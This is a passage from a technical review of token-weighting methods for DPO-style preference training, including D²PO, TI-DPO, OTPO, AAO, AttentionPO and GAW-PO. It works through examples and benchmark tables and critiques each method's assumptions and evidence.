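| Gemma-2 9B | 53.4 → 59.7 | 56.7 → 66.4 |
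| Mistral-NeMo 12B | 53.3 → 62.1 | 59.0 → 62.3 |

Four people also compared answers from the two Gemma models, 200 pairs for each benchmark. If ties count as half a win, D²PO won 67% on AlpacaEval 2 and 69% on Arena-Hard.

It is less clear that the emphasis on early tokens produced these gains. When $\gamma$ was slightly above 1, so that later tokens weighed more, the results fell below DPO's. But this also increases the total weight (at $\gamma = 1.02$, token 200 would have a weight of 51), so a better control would use the decaying weights in reverse order. The shape of the decay also mattered a great deal. Linearly decaying weights also favour early tokens, but they gave Gemma a length-controlled win rate of 54.5, only about a point above DPO.

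The size of the weights may also contribute. D²PO's weights average 0.17 in a 300-token response, so when both methods use a $\beta$ of 0.1, D²PO works more like DPO with a $\beta$ of about 0.017. Running DPO at that value would separate the two effects.

The rule suits judgements that depend on the opening, such as whether a response refuses a dangerous request, but it gives too little weight to answers that come last. If a 300-token solution ends with the number of eggs, that number has a weight of 0.0024, and a "Certainly" at the start is weighted about 420 times as heavily.

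In practice, D²PO did not damage mathematical ability more than DPO did. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 78.5% before preference training, 70.5% after DPO and 72.0% after D²PO. Gemma scored slightly higher with D²PO than with DPO. But these models were trained on general instructions, so the results do not show whether D²PO can learn from pairs that differ only in the final answer.

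### More weight for the middle

Yang and colleagues put the weight somewhere else. TI-DPO scores tokens with gradients, then mixes those scores with a bell curve, or Gaussian prior, centred on the middle of the response. For a response of $T$ tokens, the curve is

$$P(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{T-1}{2}, \quad \sigma = \frac{T}{4}.$$

The final weights are $0.7$ times the gradient scores plus $0.3$ times the curve. Both ends of the response lie about two standard deviations from the centre, so the curve gives them about 14% of the weight it gives the centre. The two position rules compare as follows for a 300-token response, with each rule's weights rescaled to average 1.

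| Rule | First token | Middle | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| D²PO, $\gamma = 0.98$ | 6.0 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian prior alone | 0.23 | 1.67 | 0.23 |

The weight of the first token varies by a factor of 26 across the rules. Each rule gives little weight to the last token, where many answers state their result. In the ten-token eggs response, the bell curve gives the first "14" the same weight as the comma after it, because they are equally close to the centre.

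Yang and colleagues justify the curve by citing *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 study by Nelson Liu and others, for the claim that models give more importance to the beginning and end of a sequence than to the middle. They want to correct this bias so that training does not neglect "the semantic core of the response". But *Lost in the Middle* examined how well models use information placed at different points in a long input. That does not determine which part of an answer a person values, since a refusal can depend on its first words and a calculation on its last.

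The correction might still be useful if the gradient scores were too high at both ends. Yang and colleagues could test this by averaging the scores by position, but they do not report doing so. They also argue that a smooth curve steadies noisy gradient scores. This is more plausible, but it does not justify a peak in the middle, since adding the same constant to every weight would also reduce the influence of noise.

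Removing the curve lowered all six category scores for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Instruction following fell from 63.5 to 60.0, and reliability fell from 86.8 to 82.5. The differences were smaller in a separate test of the mixing proportion.

| Weights | GSM8K | IFEval (instruction following) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve only | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| 70% gradient, 30% bell curve | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| Gradient only | 80.2 | 81.0 |

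A curve that uses none of the words in the response did almost as well as the gradient scores. GSM8K has about 1,300 problems, so the standard error of one score is about 1.1 points, and the differences in the GSM8K column could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also don't make clear how they combined the two parts. They scale the gradient scores to sum to 1 but describe the curve as unnormalized. If they added the curve in that form, its values in a 300-token response would sum to about 179, and the gradient scores would supply only about 1% of the total weight. If they first scaled the curve to sum to 1 as well, the two parts would have the intended proportions.

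The published example fits neither version of the curve. In a 16-word answer advising someone with a headache to see a doctor, "that" is one of the two central words and has a weight of 0.02, while "promptly" has a weight of 1.00, fifty times as much. With a scaled curve, "that" would receive at least 3% of the total weight, so a word with fifty times its weight would exceed the total. With an unscaled curve, "that" would get at least 0.3 and no word could get more than 1, so a ratio of fifty would also be impossible. The example therefore seems to show gradient scores without the curve.

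### Equal weight for long and short responses

DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, so a response's implicit reward depends on its length. Suppose a policy gives every token a log-ratio of 0.01. A chosen response of 300 tokens then has a sum of 3 and a rejected response of 200 tokens has a sum of 2, a gap that comes entirely from length. If chosen responses are usually longer, the policy can lower its loss by raising all log-ratios slightly. If the average log-ratio is negative, the shorter response has the higher sum instead.

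Shao and colleagues show how this can encourage long answers. They calculated the DPO loss for 1,000 pairs and found that it was larger when the chosen response was the longer of the two, so training concentrated on the pairs that favour long answers. D²PO reduced this imbalance. Its weights sum to almost 50 in any long response (49.9 for 300 tokens and 50.0 for 600), so it also works as a length rule.

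*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites three earlier remedies as token weights. SimPO averages over tokens, so each token's weight is one divided by the response's length. SamPO randomly selects as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains, and ignores the rest. LD-DPO gives tokens a weight of 1 up to the length of the shorter response and a smaller weight $\alpha$ after that. The table applies these rules to the eggs pair.

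| Rule | Tokens in the chosen response (12) | Tokens in the rejected response (10) | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 each | 1 each | 12 and 10 |
| SimPO | 0.083 each | 0.1 each | 1 and 1 |
| SamPO | 1 for ten random tokens, 0 for two | 1 each | 10 and 10 |
| LD-DPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1 for the first ten, 0.5 for the last two | 1 each | 11 and 10 |

None of these rules uses the content of a token, so none can identify the 14 as more important than the comma. SimPO also gives a wrong number in a 300-token response a third of the weight it would have in a 100-token response, although the judge may penalize it just as much. SamPO leaves out the decisive final 12 in one of every six draws. LD-DPO gives the final 12 full weight here only because it is the tenth token. A slightly longer greeting would push it past the limit, and in general the rule gives less weight to conclusions that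 follow a long explanation.

Unequal total weights do not fully explain why DPO produces long answers. Li and colleagues say the chosen response usually has a larger total weight than the rejected one. But in all four datasets they built for their main experiments, the chosen response was shorter on average, with a median difference of 11 to 30 tokens. DPO training on one of these datasets still raised the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 1,899 to 2,168.

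Equalizing the totals reversed that growth. When Li and colleagues scaled down every token in the longer response by the same factor, so that both totals matched the shorter length, the average answer length fell to 1,796. The length-controlled win rate rose from 48.1 to 52.6, but the raw win rate fell from 51.5 to 46.4. The rule corrects the growth in length, but it doesn't identify which tokens in a response are important because it scales them all equally.

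### More weight for matching tokens

Li and colleagues propose OTPO, which gives the most weight to tokens that have a close counterpart in the other response. They reason that an answer to the question is likely to appear in both responses in some form, while digressions differ. They compare this to majority voting, in which the most frequent answer wins.

To find counterparts, OTPO uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving amounts from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Each token starts with one unit. The cost $M_{ij}$ of moving a unit from chosen token $i$ to rejected token $j$ is the distance between their hidden states, the lists of numbers by which the model represents each token in its context. OTPO finds the amounts $\Gamma_{ij}$ that minimize

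$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}M_{ij} + \epsilon_1\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_2\big[\text{KL}(\Gamma\mathbf{1},\mathbf{1}) + \text{KL}(\Gamma^\top\mathbf{1},\mathbf{1})\big].$$

The term with $\epsilon_1$ spreads the amounts over several matches. The term with $\epsilon_2$ keeps each token's total near 1 but allows a smaller total for a token without a good match. A token's weight is the total it sends or receives, and OTPO rescales the weights in each response to sum to the length of the shorter response.

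A shortened version of the eggs pair shows the result. The chosen response is "Certainly 12 eggs" and the rejected one is "14 eggs". Suppose the distance is 0 between the two copies of "eggs", 0.5 between the two numbers, 2 between a number and "eggs", and 3 between "Certainly" and anything else. With $\epsilon_1 = 1$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.2$, which Li and colleagues used for UltraFeedback, the rescaled amounts are:

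| Chosen token | Amount matched to "14" | Amount matched to "eggs" | Weight of the chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| "12" | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| "eggs" | 0.13 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| **Weight of the rejected token** | **0.85** | **1.15** | **2.00 in total** |

(Some sums differ by 0.01 because of rounding.) OTPO gives the polite opening little weight because nothing in the other response matches it. The Gaussian prior also gives openings little weight, but regardless of their content. OTPO also treats 12 and 14 as playing the same part in their sentences, but it gives the highest weight to "eggs", which is the same in both responses.

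Weight on identical text can also be wasted. Li and colleagues write the weighted difference between the responses as a sum over pairs of tokens, where each $\Gamma_{ij}$ multiplies the difference between two log-ratios. When a pair consists of the same token following the same text in both responses, the two log-ratios are equal, so the term is zero however large the weight. Because the total weight is fixed, this leaves less for tokens that could have an effect.

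The rule is least suitable when one response is better because of something the other leaves out. Suppose two answers recommend the same medicine, but only the chosen one warns against taking it with alcohol. A judge may prefer that answer because of the warning, but OTPO gives the warning a low weight because it has no counterpart in the other answer.

Li and colleagues tested OTPO on two Llama models, with pairs built from UltraFeedback and from HelpSteer2, a smaller preference dataset. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

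| Method | 8B, UltraFeedback | 8B, HelpSteer2 | 3B, UltraFeedback | 3B, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.1 | 27.9 | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| SimPO | 47.6 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 19.0 |
| SamPO | 52.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| LD-DPO | 52.1 | 28.6 | 26.6 | 20.3 |
| OTPO | 53.4 | 29.6 | 27.0 | 20.5 |

OTPO beats the best rival in every column, but by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. Li and colleagues mark all four leads as significant with 99% confidence. That is hard to believe for the last column, where the lead amounts to fewer than two of the benchmark's 805 questions. In their introduction, they claim a gain of up to 10.9% over DPO, which is a relative gain and corresponds to 5.2 points.

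Most of that gain comes from equalizing the totals. Li and colleagues also tested the matching and the equal totals separately, using the 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback.

| Matching | Equal totals | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (DPO) | No | 48.1 | 51.5 | 2,168 |
| Yes | No | 48.5 | 52.1 | 2,167 |
| No | Yes | 52.6 | 46.4 | 1,796 |
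| Yes (OTPO) | Yes | 53.4 | 47.6 | 1,791 |

Equalizing the totals adds 4.5 points by itself, while matching adds 0.4 points by itself and 0.8 when the totals are equal. A simpler form of matching, which compares each token with the average of the other response, reached 53.3, so optimal transport contributed almost nothing here. Matching may matter more on HelpSteer2, where SamPO does worse than DPO even though it equalizes the totals. Li and colleagues did not run the same test on that dataset.

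OTPO did better in summarization, beating SamPO by 8.6 points over 256 test cases. The evaluation counted every summary of more than 48 words as a loss, which helps any method that produces short text. Two people also compared each method's answers to 50 questions with the untrained model's. They preferred OTPO's answers 62% and 64% of the time, and DPO's 46% and 50% of the time. However, training with OTPO on UltraFeedback lowered the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 75.6% to 70.5%, while DPO lowered it to 75.0%.

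Li and colleagues also compared their weights with the effect of editing the text, which the papers on the other rules did not do. They replaced one token at a time with a blank padding token and recorded how much ArmoRM's score for the response fell. The falls had a correlation of 0.76 with OTPO's weights. ArmoRM was the right model for this test because it had also labelled the training pairs. But they illustrate the result with a single response about the capital of France and do not say how many responses the correlation covers. The test also measures only which tokens support the score of one response, although a preference depends on the scores of two.

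### Less weight for matching tokens

The rule in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO; Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) rests on the opposite assumption. AAO treats words that occur in both responses as "ambiguous" because DPO raises their probability in one response and lowers it in the other. Li, Yin and colleagues argue that these changes conflict and make training less effective.

The conflict is less serious than this suggests. Under uniform weights, the two pushes cancel harmlessly when the preceding text is the same. When the preceding text differs, a model can make the same word more likely in one context and less likely in the other. The pushes interfere when the contexts are similar but not identical, and reducing both weights may help in those cases.

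AAO compares tokens by their input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each vocabulary item before the model takes context into account. A token's score $s$ is its greatest similarity to any token in the other response, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A small added network sets two thresholds, $a$ and $b$, with $a > b$, and the weight is

$$w = \begin{cases} (1-s)^2 & \text{if } s > a,\\ 1 & \text{if } b < s < a,\\ 1+s & \text{if } s < b. \end{cases}$$

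(The printed formula for $s$ rescales each token's similarities separately before taking the largest, which would give every token a score of 1 and a weight of 0. The accompanying text describes rescaling over all pairs of tokens, which avoids this.)

Li and colleagues intend to emphasize distinctive tokens, but the weights do not rise steadily as tokens become more distinctive. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.4, a score of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.01 and a score of 0.6 gives a weight of 1. The weight jumps to almost 1.4 just below a score of 0.4, then falls back to 1 as the score drops to 0. The most distinctive token, with a score of 0, therefore gets the same weight as a token in the middle group.

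Part of the training for the thresholds also cannot work as described. One added loss is meant to reduce the cosine similarity between the weighted embeddings of the two responses. Multiplying an embedding by a positive weight does not change its cosine similarity to another embedding, so this loss cannot help choose between weights.

On the eggs pair, AAO weights the rejected response as most readers would want. The eight tokens other than the 14s all occur in the chosen response, so their weights fall to zero. Both 14s keep their weight as long as the embeddings of 14 and 12 are not too similar. But in the chosen response, "Certainly" has no match in the rejected response and can get as much weight as the correct number.

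Li and colleagues report gains over DPO of up to 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 15.0 points on Arena-Hard in tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. AAO needs no external model or extra data.

Dutulescu and colleagues object that input embeddings ignore context, so a rejected token counts as shared if the same token occurs anywhere in the chosen response. In their example, a wrong operand "2" has a match because the chosen response uses a 2 elsewhere in its calculation. The same would happen if the rejected eggs response read "3 × 3 = 9, so 9 eggs." Its mistake is the second 3, but AAO would remove that token's penalty because the chosen response also contains a 3.

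A rule that respects word order avoids this error. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) finds where two responses differ using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another. Lining up "3 × 3 = 9" with "3 × 4 = 12" shows which operand is wrong. The method gives extra weight to the differing tokens, especially where the policy has low confidence. But two independently written answers to the same question may share very little wording, and the rule would then mark almost every token as different. The method therefore first creates a version of the chosen response that is closer to the rejected one.

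### Does shared text matter to the judge?

OTPO and AAO can weight the same word in opposite ways. In one OTPO example, the chosen response says that the capital of France is Paris and mentions the city's art and history. The rejected response says "That's Paris, I guess" and lists writers born there. OTPO gives the tokens of "The capital of France is Paris" weights above 1.5, and gives most of the text that differs between the responses weights below 0.7. AAO would reduce the weight of "Paris" to almost zero because the word occurs in both responses.

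Whether shared or differing tokens count as important depends on the edit used to test them. Deleting "Paris" from the chosen response would probably reverse the judge's verdict, so by that test the shared answer is important. But the answer does not explain why one response beat the other, because both contain it. Finding the reason would require editing the parts that differ, for instance by removing "I guess" from the rejected response, and asking the judge again.

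## Do gradients and attention avoid these biases?

A gradient measures how much one number in a model's calculation would change if another changed slightly. An attention weight measures how much one position in the text draws on another. Neither depends directly on how probable a token was, so scores built from them need not favour unusual names or ignore a predictable "not". Whether such a score provides any information about the judge depends on which quantity the gradient is taken of, or which position the attention is read from. The three methods below differ in these choices.

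### TI-DPO: which words affect the next token?

Yang and colleagues, the team behind Token-Importance Guided DPO (TI-DPO), score each response separately. The model turns every token into an embedding $e_i$, runs the sequence through its layers, and computes logits for the next token at the last position. TI-DPO takes the largest of these logits, $z_{\max}$, and scores each token by

$$I_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} z_{\max} \rVert_1 = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial z_{\max}}{\partial e_i[k]} \right|,$$

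where $k$ runs over the numbers in the embedding. It then rescales the scores to sum to 1 and mixes them with the bell curve described earlier.

The sum of absolute values, $I_i$, measures worst-case sensitivity. If every number in a token's embedding moved by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction had the most effect, $z_{\max}$ would change by about $\epsilon I_i$. The combined change may not move the embedding toward that of any real word.

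The larger problem is that TI-DPO ranks tokens by their influence on the prediction of a single token. In Yang and colleagues' notation, this is the last token of the response, which the model predicts from all the tokens before it. In "3 × 4 = 14, so 14 eggs.", the last token is the full stop, and its logit probably depends very little on whether the count is right. If the input includes the full stop, the ranking instead measures influence on whatever the model would write after the answer.

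Yang and colleagues call a token critical if it has a significant effect on the reward, but their formula doesn't include the reward, the other response or the preference label. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses would therefore leave every gradient score the same. A gradient of a reward model's output would at least concern a judgement, but it would still describe the effect of tiny changes to embeddings, not of replacing one word with another.

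The score also has no sign. A word that raises the target logit gets the same weight as one that lowers it by the same amount, and the training loss then raises the probability of both in a chosen response and lowers the probability of both in a rejected one. A correct step in a wrong answer can therefore receive a heavy penalty because the ending depends on it. Dutulescu and colleagues make a similar objection to TI-DPO. The score is also an imperfect measure of influence on the next token, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. A word that had this effect would score high without affecting the prediction.

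In Yang and colleagues' headache example, "seek", "avoid" and "self-medicating" score about 0.9 in the chosen answer, just below "promptly". In the rejected answer, which suggests taking painkillers casually, the highest scores are for "casually" (1.00), "fine" (0.97) and "painkillers" (0.91).

These words look like sensible choices, but the illustrative example doesn't test whether they are, since nobody changed a word and asked a judge again. Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. "Take", the verb in the bad advice, scores 0.03. "Should" scores 0.06 in the rejected answer and 0.82 in an intermediate answer that recommends rest. The last word of each answer scores at least 0.89, perhaps because of its meaning or because it is next to the position where TI-DPO measures the logit.

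For 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, Yang and colleagues also correlated the average of the five highest token weights for each question with whether the model answered correctly. The correlations range from 0.18 to 0.35, and with 100 questions, chance alone can easily produce a correlation just below 0.2. Across the six benchmarks, the typical weight has a correlation of 0.65 with TI-DPO's improvement over DPO, but with six data points a correlation needs to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Stronger correlations would still not show that the weights identify the important words, because the average of the top five weights does not depend on which words have them.

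To prove that TI-DPO reaches a higher reward than DPO, Yang and colleagues assume the point at issue, that tokens irrelevant to the reward have weights near zero. A supporting lemma about noise requires only that those tokens have weights below 1, which a uniform weight of 0.5 would also satisfy.

They also suggest using the weights to detect bias. If training reinforces a stereotype, they expect the pronoun or adjective responsible to get a high weight. The formula gives little reason to expect this, since a pronoun that influenced the labellers may have no effect on the last logit. Computing the scores takes one extra backward pass per response, which roughly doubles the training time.

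### AttentionPO: where does a model look when it judges?

AttentionPO, a method by Huang and colleagues, shows the reference model both responses without the preference label and asks it to name the better one by answering A or B. It then measures the attention from this verdict to each token of the two responses.

In each layer of the model, a position assigns weights $\alpha_i$ to itself and all earlier positions. The weights sum to 1, and the position takes in the sum

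$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a list of numbers computed from position $i$. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. AttentionPO uses the last layer and averages $\alpha_i$ over the heads. It repeats the procedure with the responses in the opposite order, averages the two sets of weights, and rescales them to sum to 1 within each response. This takes two extra forward passes per pair and no extra training.

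Swapping the order reduces the effect of any attention bias toward the first or second response, but does not remove it. AttentionPO averages the attention before rescaling it, so if a response gets 10% of the attention in one order and 30% in the other, the second order contributes three quarters of its total weight. AttentionPO also uses the attention regardless of which response the model prefers, so the weights can come from a judgement that contradicts the dataset's label.

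Language models tend to give a lot of attention to the first tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. This pattern is called an attention sink, and Huang and colleagues also found it within responses. In a Llama-3-8B model with only supervised fine-tuning (the SFT model), the first three tokens of a response held 12.55%, 3.35% and 2.55% of the weight. An equal share would be 0.37% in a chosen response of average length (269 tokens), so the first token held about 34 times an equal share. In the Instruct version of the model, the first three tokens held 8.25%, 2.11% and 1.55%.

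Their correction resets the first token to an equal share in any response of at least five tokens and scales up the other tokens to compensate. This raises the second token's share in the average response from 3.35% to about 3.8%, which is ten times an equal share, so much of the emphasis on openings remains. The reset also applies regardless of the first token's meaning. This is suitable when a response begins with "Certainly", but not always when it begins with "No", because that token may be the whole answer.

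A smaller problem is that the tokenizer can split a response differently in the judging prompt than in training, especially among the first and last few tokens. AttentionPO matches the two versions by edit distance and gives unmatched tokens a weight of zero, so a final answer could occasionally drop out of the loss. Huang and colleagues report that in most cases more than 95% of the tokens match.

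Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the highest average weights among those that occur at least 100 times, and some of them resemble verdicts. For the SFT model, the list for chosen responses begins with "True", "idence" (the end of a word such as "evidence") and "Neutral", and also includes "False", "No", "Positive" and "Yes". For the Instruct model, it includes "YES", "False" and the beginnings of negations such as "doesn't" and "wouldn't".

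The weight on negations is encouraging, because probability-based scores tend to miss a predictable "not". The weight on the other words has more than one possible explanation. "True" may be the answer to a true-or-false question, in which case its weight is justified. Or the model may attend to words that resemble a verdict because it is about to output one, whether or not those words matter to the comparison.

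The third explanation is response length. The listed weights are shares of a response's total, so they tend to be larger in short responses, and one-word answers such as "Neutral" are common in classification tasks. The highest listed value, an average of 0.82 for "Ye" in rejected responses, almost certainly comes from responses only a few tokens long. AttentionPO multiplies the weights by response length before training, but the listed values don't include this adjustment. Comparing "True" as an answer with "True" in running text of similar length would help to separate these explanations.

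Huang and colleagues compared layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32 of the 32-layer Instruct model. The last layer gave the best training results, and the first did better than those in the middle. They leave explaining this pattern to future work.

The first-layer result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the weights reflect a judgement. In that layer the positions have not yet exchanged any information. Apart from the rescaling, the attention from the verdict position to a token can therefore depend only on which token it is and how far away it is, not on whether the answer is right. Both 14s in the eggs response would get nearly the same weight there, and so would a 14 at the same distance in a correct answer.

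The table shows other variants of the method with the Instruct model. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much attention reaches each input token. For the last row, the model wrote a rating from 1 to 5 for the importance of each part of a response.

| Source of the weights | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
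| Last layer, sink corrected | 60.8 | 58.3 | 7.19 | 52.1 |
| Last layer, sink left in | 61.1 | 57.3 | 6.93 | 51.6 |
| Attention rollout | 54.8 | 54.9 | 6.71 | 48.2 |
| The model's own ratings | 58.0 | 57.8 | 6.89 | 61.4 |

Huang and colleagues write that leaving the sink in lowers performance on all benchmarks, but the length-controlled win rate is slightly higher when the sink is left in. All the differences in that row are small even though one opening token had about thirty times its share of the weight, so training can evidently tolerate a large and obvious error in the scores.

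Rollout did worse than the last layer alone, although Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which combined attention agreed better with known importance scores than raw attention did. If that also holds here, the more accurate measure of importance produced the weaker model. The ratings in words did much better on Arena-Hard, but the Instruct model could reproduce the responses accurately enough for only about 10,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. Huang and colleagues trained on those for up to five epochs instead of one, so the runs differed in training pairs and epochs as well as in the source of the weights.

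One experiment suggests that the weights depend on how good the judge is. When the SFT model trained with attention from the stronger Instruct model, its Arena-Hard win rate rose from 49.7% to 58.2%. When the Instruct model trained with the SFT model's attention, its win rate fell from 52.1% to 45.7%. A better judge may attend to more important tokens, but the Instruct model's attention could also work better for training for reasons unrelated to its verdicts.

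### Does attention explain an output?

AttentionPO assumes that tokens receiving more attention during a judgement are more important to it. Researchers have debated this since before large language models became common. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that attention explains a prediction only if it agrees with other measures of importance and if changing the attention would change the prediction.

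They tested small networks with a single attention layer on text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared how attention ranked words with the rankings from gradients and from leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is removed. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. A value of 0.4 therefore means agreement on 70% of pairs. Ranges in the table cover the different classes in a dataset.

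| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

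A BiLSTM reads the text in both directions, so its representation of each word contains information about the words around it. The averaging network processes each word separately before attention combines them. Attention agrees with the gradients much better in the averaging network, probably because each attention weight there applies to a representation of only one word.

Language models such as Llama also mix information between positions in every layer. By the last layer, the full stop after "14 eggs" may carry the meaning of the whole answer. The judge might get the count by attending heavily to that full stop, but AttentionPO would then give the weight to the full stop rather than the number.

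Jain and Wallace tested the other requirement by changing the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the network attended strongly to "waste". They found a very different set of weights that emphasized "was" instead but left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the cause of the prediction is misleading.

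*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a reply to their paper, calls the two requirements consistency and exclusivity. Exclusivity is more questionable, because a prediction can have several sufficient grounds. Even if the network would give the same output with different attention, the attention it did use may still have played a part. Mixing also complicates the film example, since the network's representation of "was" may already contain information from "waste".

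The results may also vary with the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used a related method, training a second model to give similar outputs with different attention. This worked for classification but did not produce different attention for question answering or sentence-pair tasks. Comparing two responses resembles the latter tasks at least as much as it resembles classifying film reviews, so the alternative attention patterns found in classifiers may be weak evidence about AttentionPO.

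Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether attention helps people even on tasks where it correlates well with feature importance. They concluded from experiments with human participants that it does not work as an explanation. However, they measured how much attention increased people's trust in and reliance on a model. An accurate explanation of a bad decision should reduce trust, so this result is only limited evidence about whether attention identifies the right tokens.

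AttentionPO has a further difficulty that single-layer networks do not, because information reaches the verdict position in all 32 layers and each layer adds to what is already there. The choice between A and B may be determined before the last layer, in which case the attention in that layer has little effect on it. Even a token with a large $\alpha_i$ contributes little to the sum if its $v_i$ is small. Huang and colleagues review part of this debate and state that they do not assume attention is interpretable. Their claim is about training, where the evidence is stronger.

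### GAW-PO: which penalties would harm the chosen response?

GAW-PO, by Dutulescu and colleagues, takes gradients with respect to the model's parameters instead of its embeddings. These gradients describe what a training step would do. Let $g_t^-$ be the gradient of a rejected token's log-probability and $g^+$ the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability. Penalizing the token with a small step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_t^-$, which changes the chosen response's log-probability by approximately

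$$-\eta\,\langle g_t^-, g^+ \rangle.$$

If the inner product is positive, the penalty also makes the chosen response less likely, so GAW-PO weakens the penalty. If the product is negative, the penalty makes the chosen response more likely, so GAW-PO keeps more of the penalty. Unlike TI-DPO's score, GAW-PO's score has a sign and depends on which response the judge preferred.

The method makes two changes to this basic idea. One is the division by $2(1-p)$ described earlier, which applies to each chosen token's gradient. The other is a second direction, the average over all chosen responses in the dataset. GAW-PO compares each rejected token with both directions and uses the larger of the two inner products as the score $s_t$. The weight is then

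$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right).$$

The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, because the denominator is the largest absolute score in the response. Since $\sigma$ increases with its argument, the weight must lie between

$$\sigma(-1) = \frac{1}{1+e} \approx 0.27 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma(1) = \frac{e}{1+e} \approx 0.73.$$

The largest possible weight is $e$ (about 2.7) times the smallest. A token with no alignment in either direction gets a weight of 0.5. Even the most heavily weighted token is penalized at least 27% less than in standard DPO, although Dutulescu and colleagues describe the weights of conflicting tokens as closer to 1. The average weight in their data is 0.489.

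A simplified calculation shows how the rule treats the eggs pair. It uses only the gradients on the logits and compares each rejected token with its counterpart in the chosen response. As before, the model gives 12 a probability of 0.98 after "3 × 4 =" and splits the rest between 14 and another number. Suppose that in each response it then repeats the product already written there with probability 0.95. The remaining 0.05 goes to 12 in the rejected response and to an unrelated word in the chosen one. "So" has a probability of 0.30 in both, and the squared probabilities at that position sum to 0.15.

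| Rejected token | Chosen counterpart | Inner product | After dividing by 2(1 − p) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "14" | "12" | −0.029 | −0.74 | 0.73 |
| Second "14" | "12" | −0.0025 | −0.025 | 0.51 |
| "so" | "so" | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The shared word gets the weakest penalty and the multiplication mistake gets the strongest. The second 14 gets an almost neutral weight, although it decides the verdict of a judge who reads only the count. GAW-PO divides out the effect of probability for chosen tokens but not for rejected ones, so a rejected token that the model predicted confidently has a small gradient and usually a score near zero. Some of the bias toward surprising tokens therefore remains, although a surprising token can now get either a high or a low weight.

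Like its near-zero surprisal, a neutral weight on the copied 14 may suit training. GAW-PO is designed to measure interference between updates, which can differ from what the judge noticed. Suppose a judge rejects a response for its flattering opening, but many chosen responses elsewhere in the dataset open similarly. The opening's token gradients may then align with the dataset's average direction, and GAW-PO would protect the words that led to the rejection. GAW-PO makes this more likely by taking the larger of two inner products, because a token that strongly conflicts with the chosen response in its own pair can still count as neutral or useful. The average direction supplied the larger product for 20.8% of rejected tokens.

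Rescaling within each response has side effects too. If one token has a score ten times as large as any other, all the others get weights between 0.475 and 0.525. A response with only negligible alignments also gets as wide a range of weights as one with strong conflicts.

The published examples fit the simplified calculation. In one, the prompt asks for a bare list of drug combinations, and the rejected response wraps the list in a code block and invents a combination. The code block's opening mark, the first piece of the invented entry and the entry's label have high weights. The closing mark and the rest of the invented name have low weights because the preceding text makes them predictable. In another example, where the prompt did not forbid a code block, the same opening mark has a low weight. These are a few selected cases, but they show a sensitivity to context that AAO lacks.

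### The cost of the gradients, and training with a small β

A separate gradient for every rejected token would be far too large to store. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore attach a small set of parameters, called an adapter, to the frozen model and take gradients only with respect to those. The adapter has about 160 million parameters, initialized from the main components of the model's weight matrices. They use it only to compute these gradients, and the later training updates the full model.

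They also use forward-mode differentiation to avoid computing individual token gradients. It calculates how all the token log-probabilities would change if the parameters moved in a given direction, and those changes are the required inner products. One pass handles every token in a response, so each pair needs one pass for each of the two directions, plus one ordinary backward pass to find the chosen direction. This took roughly 63 GPU-hours for about 209,000 pairs, compared with 40 for a training run. The weights can be reused in later runs, but they are based on the model before training, and the gradients change as it learns. It is also unclear how closely the adapter's gradients match those of the full model.

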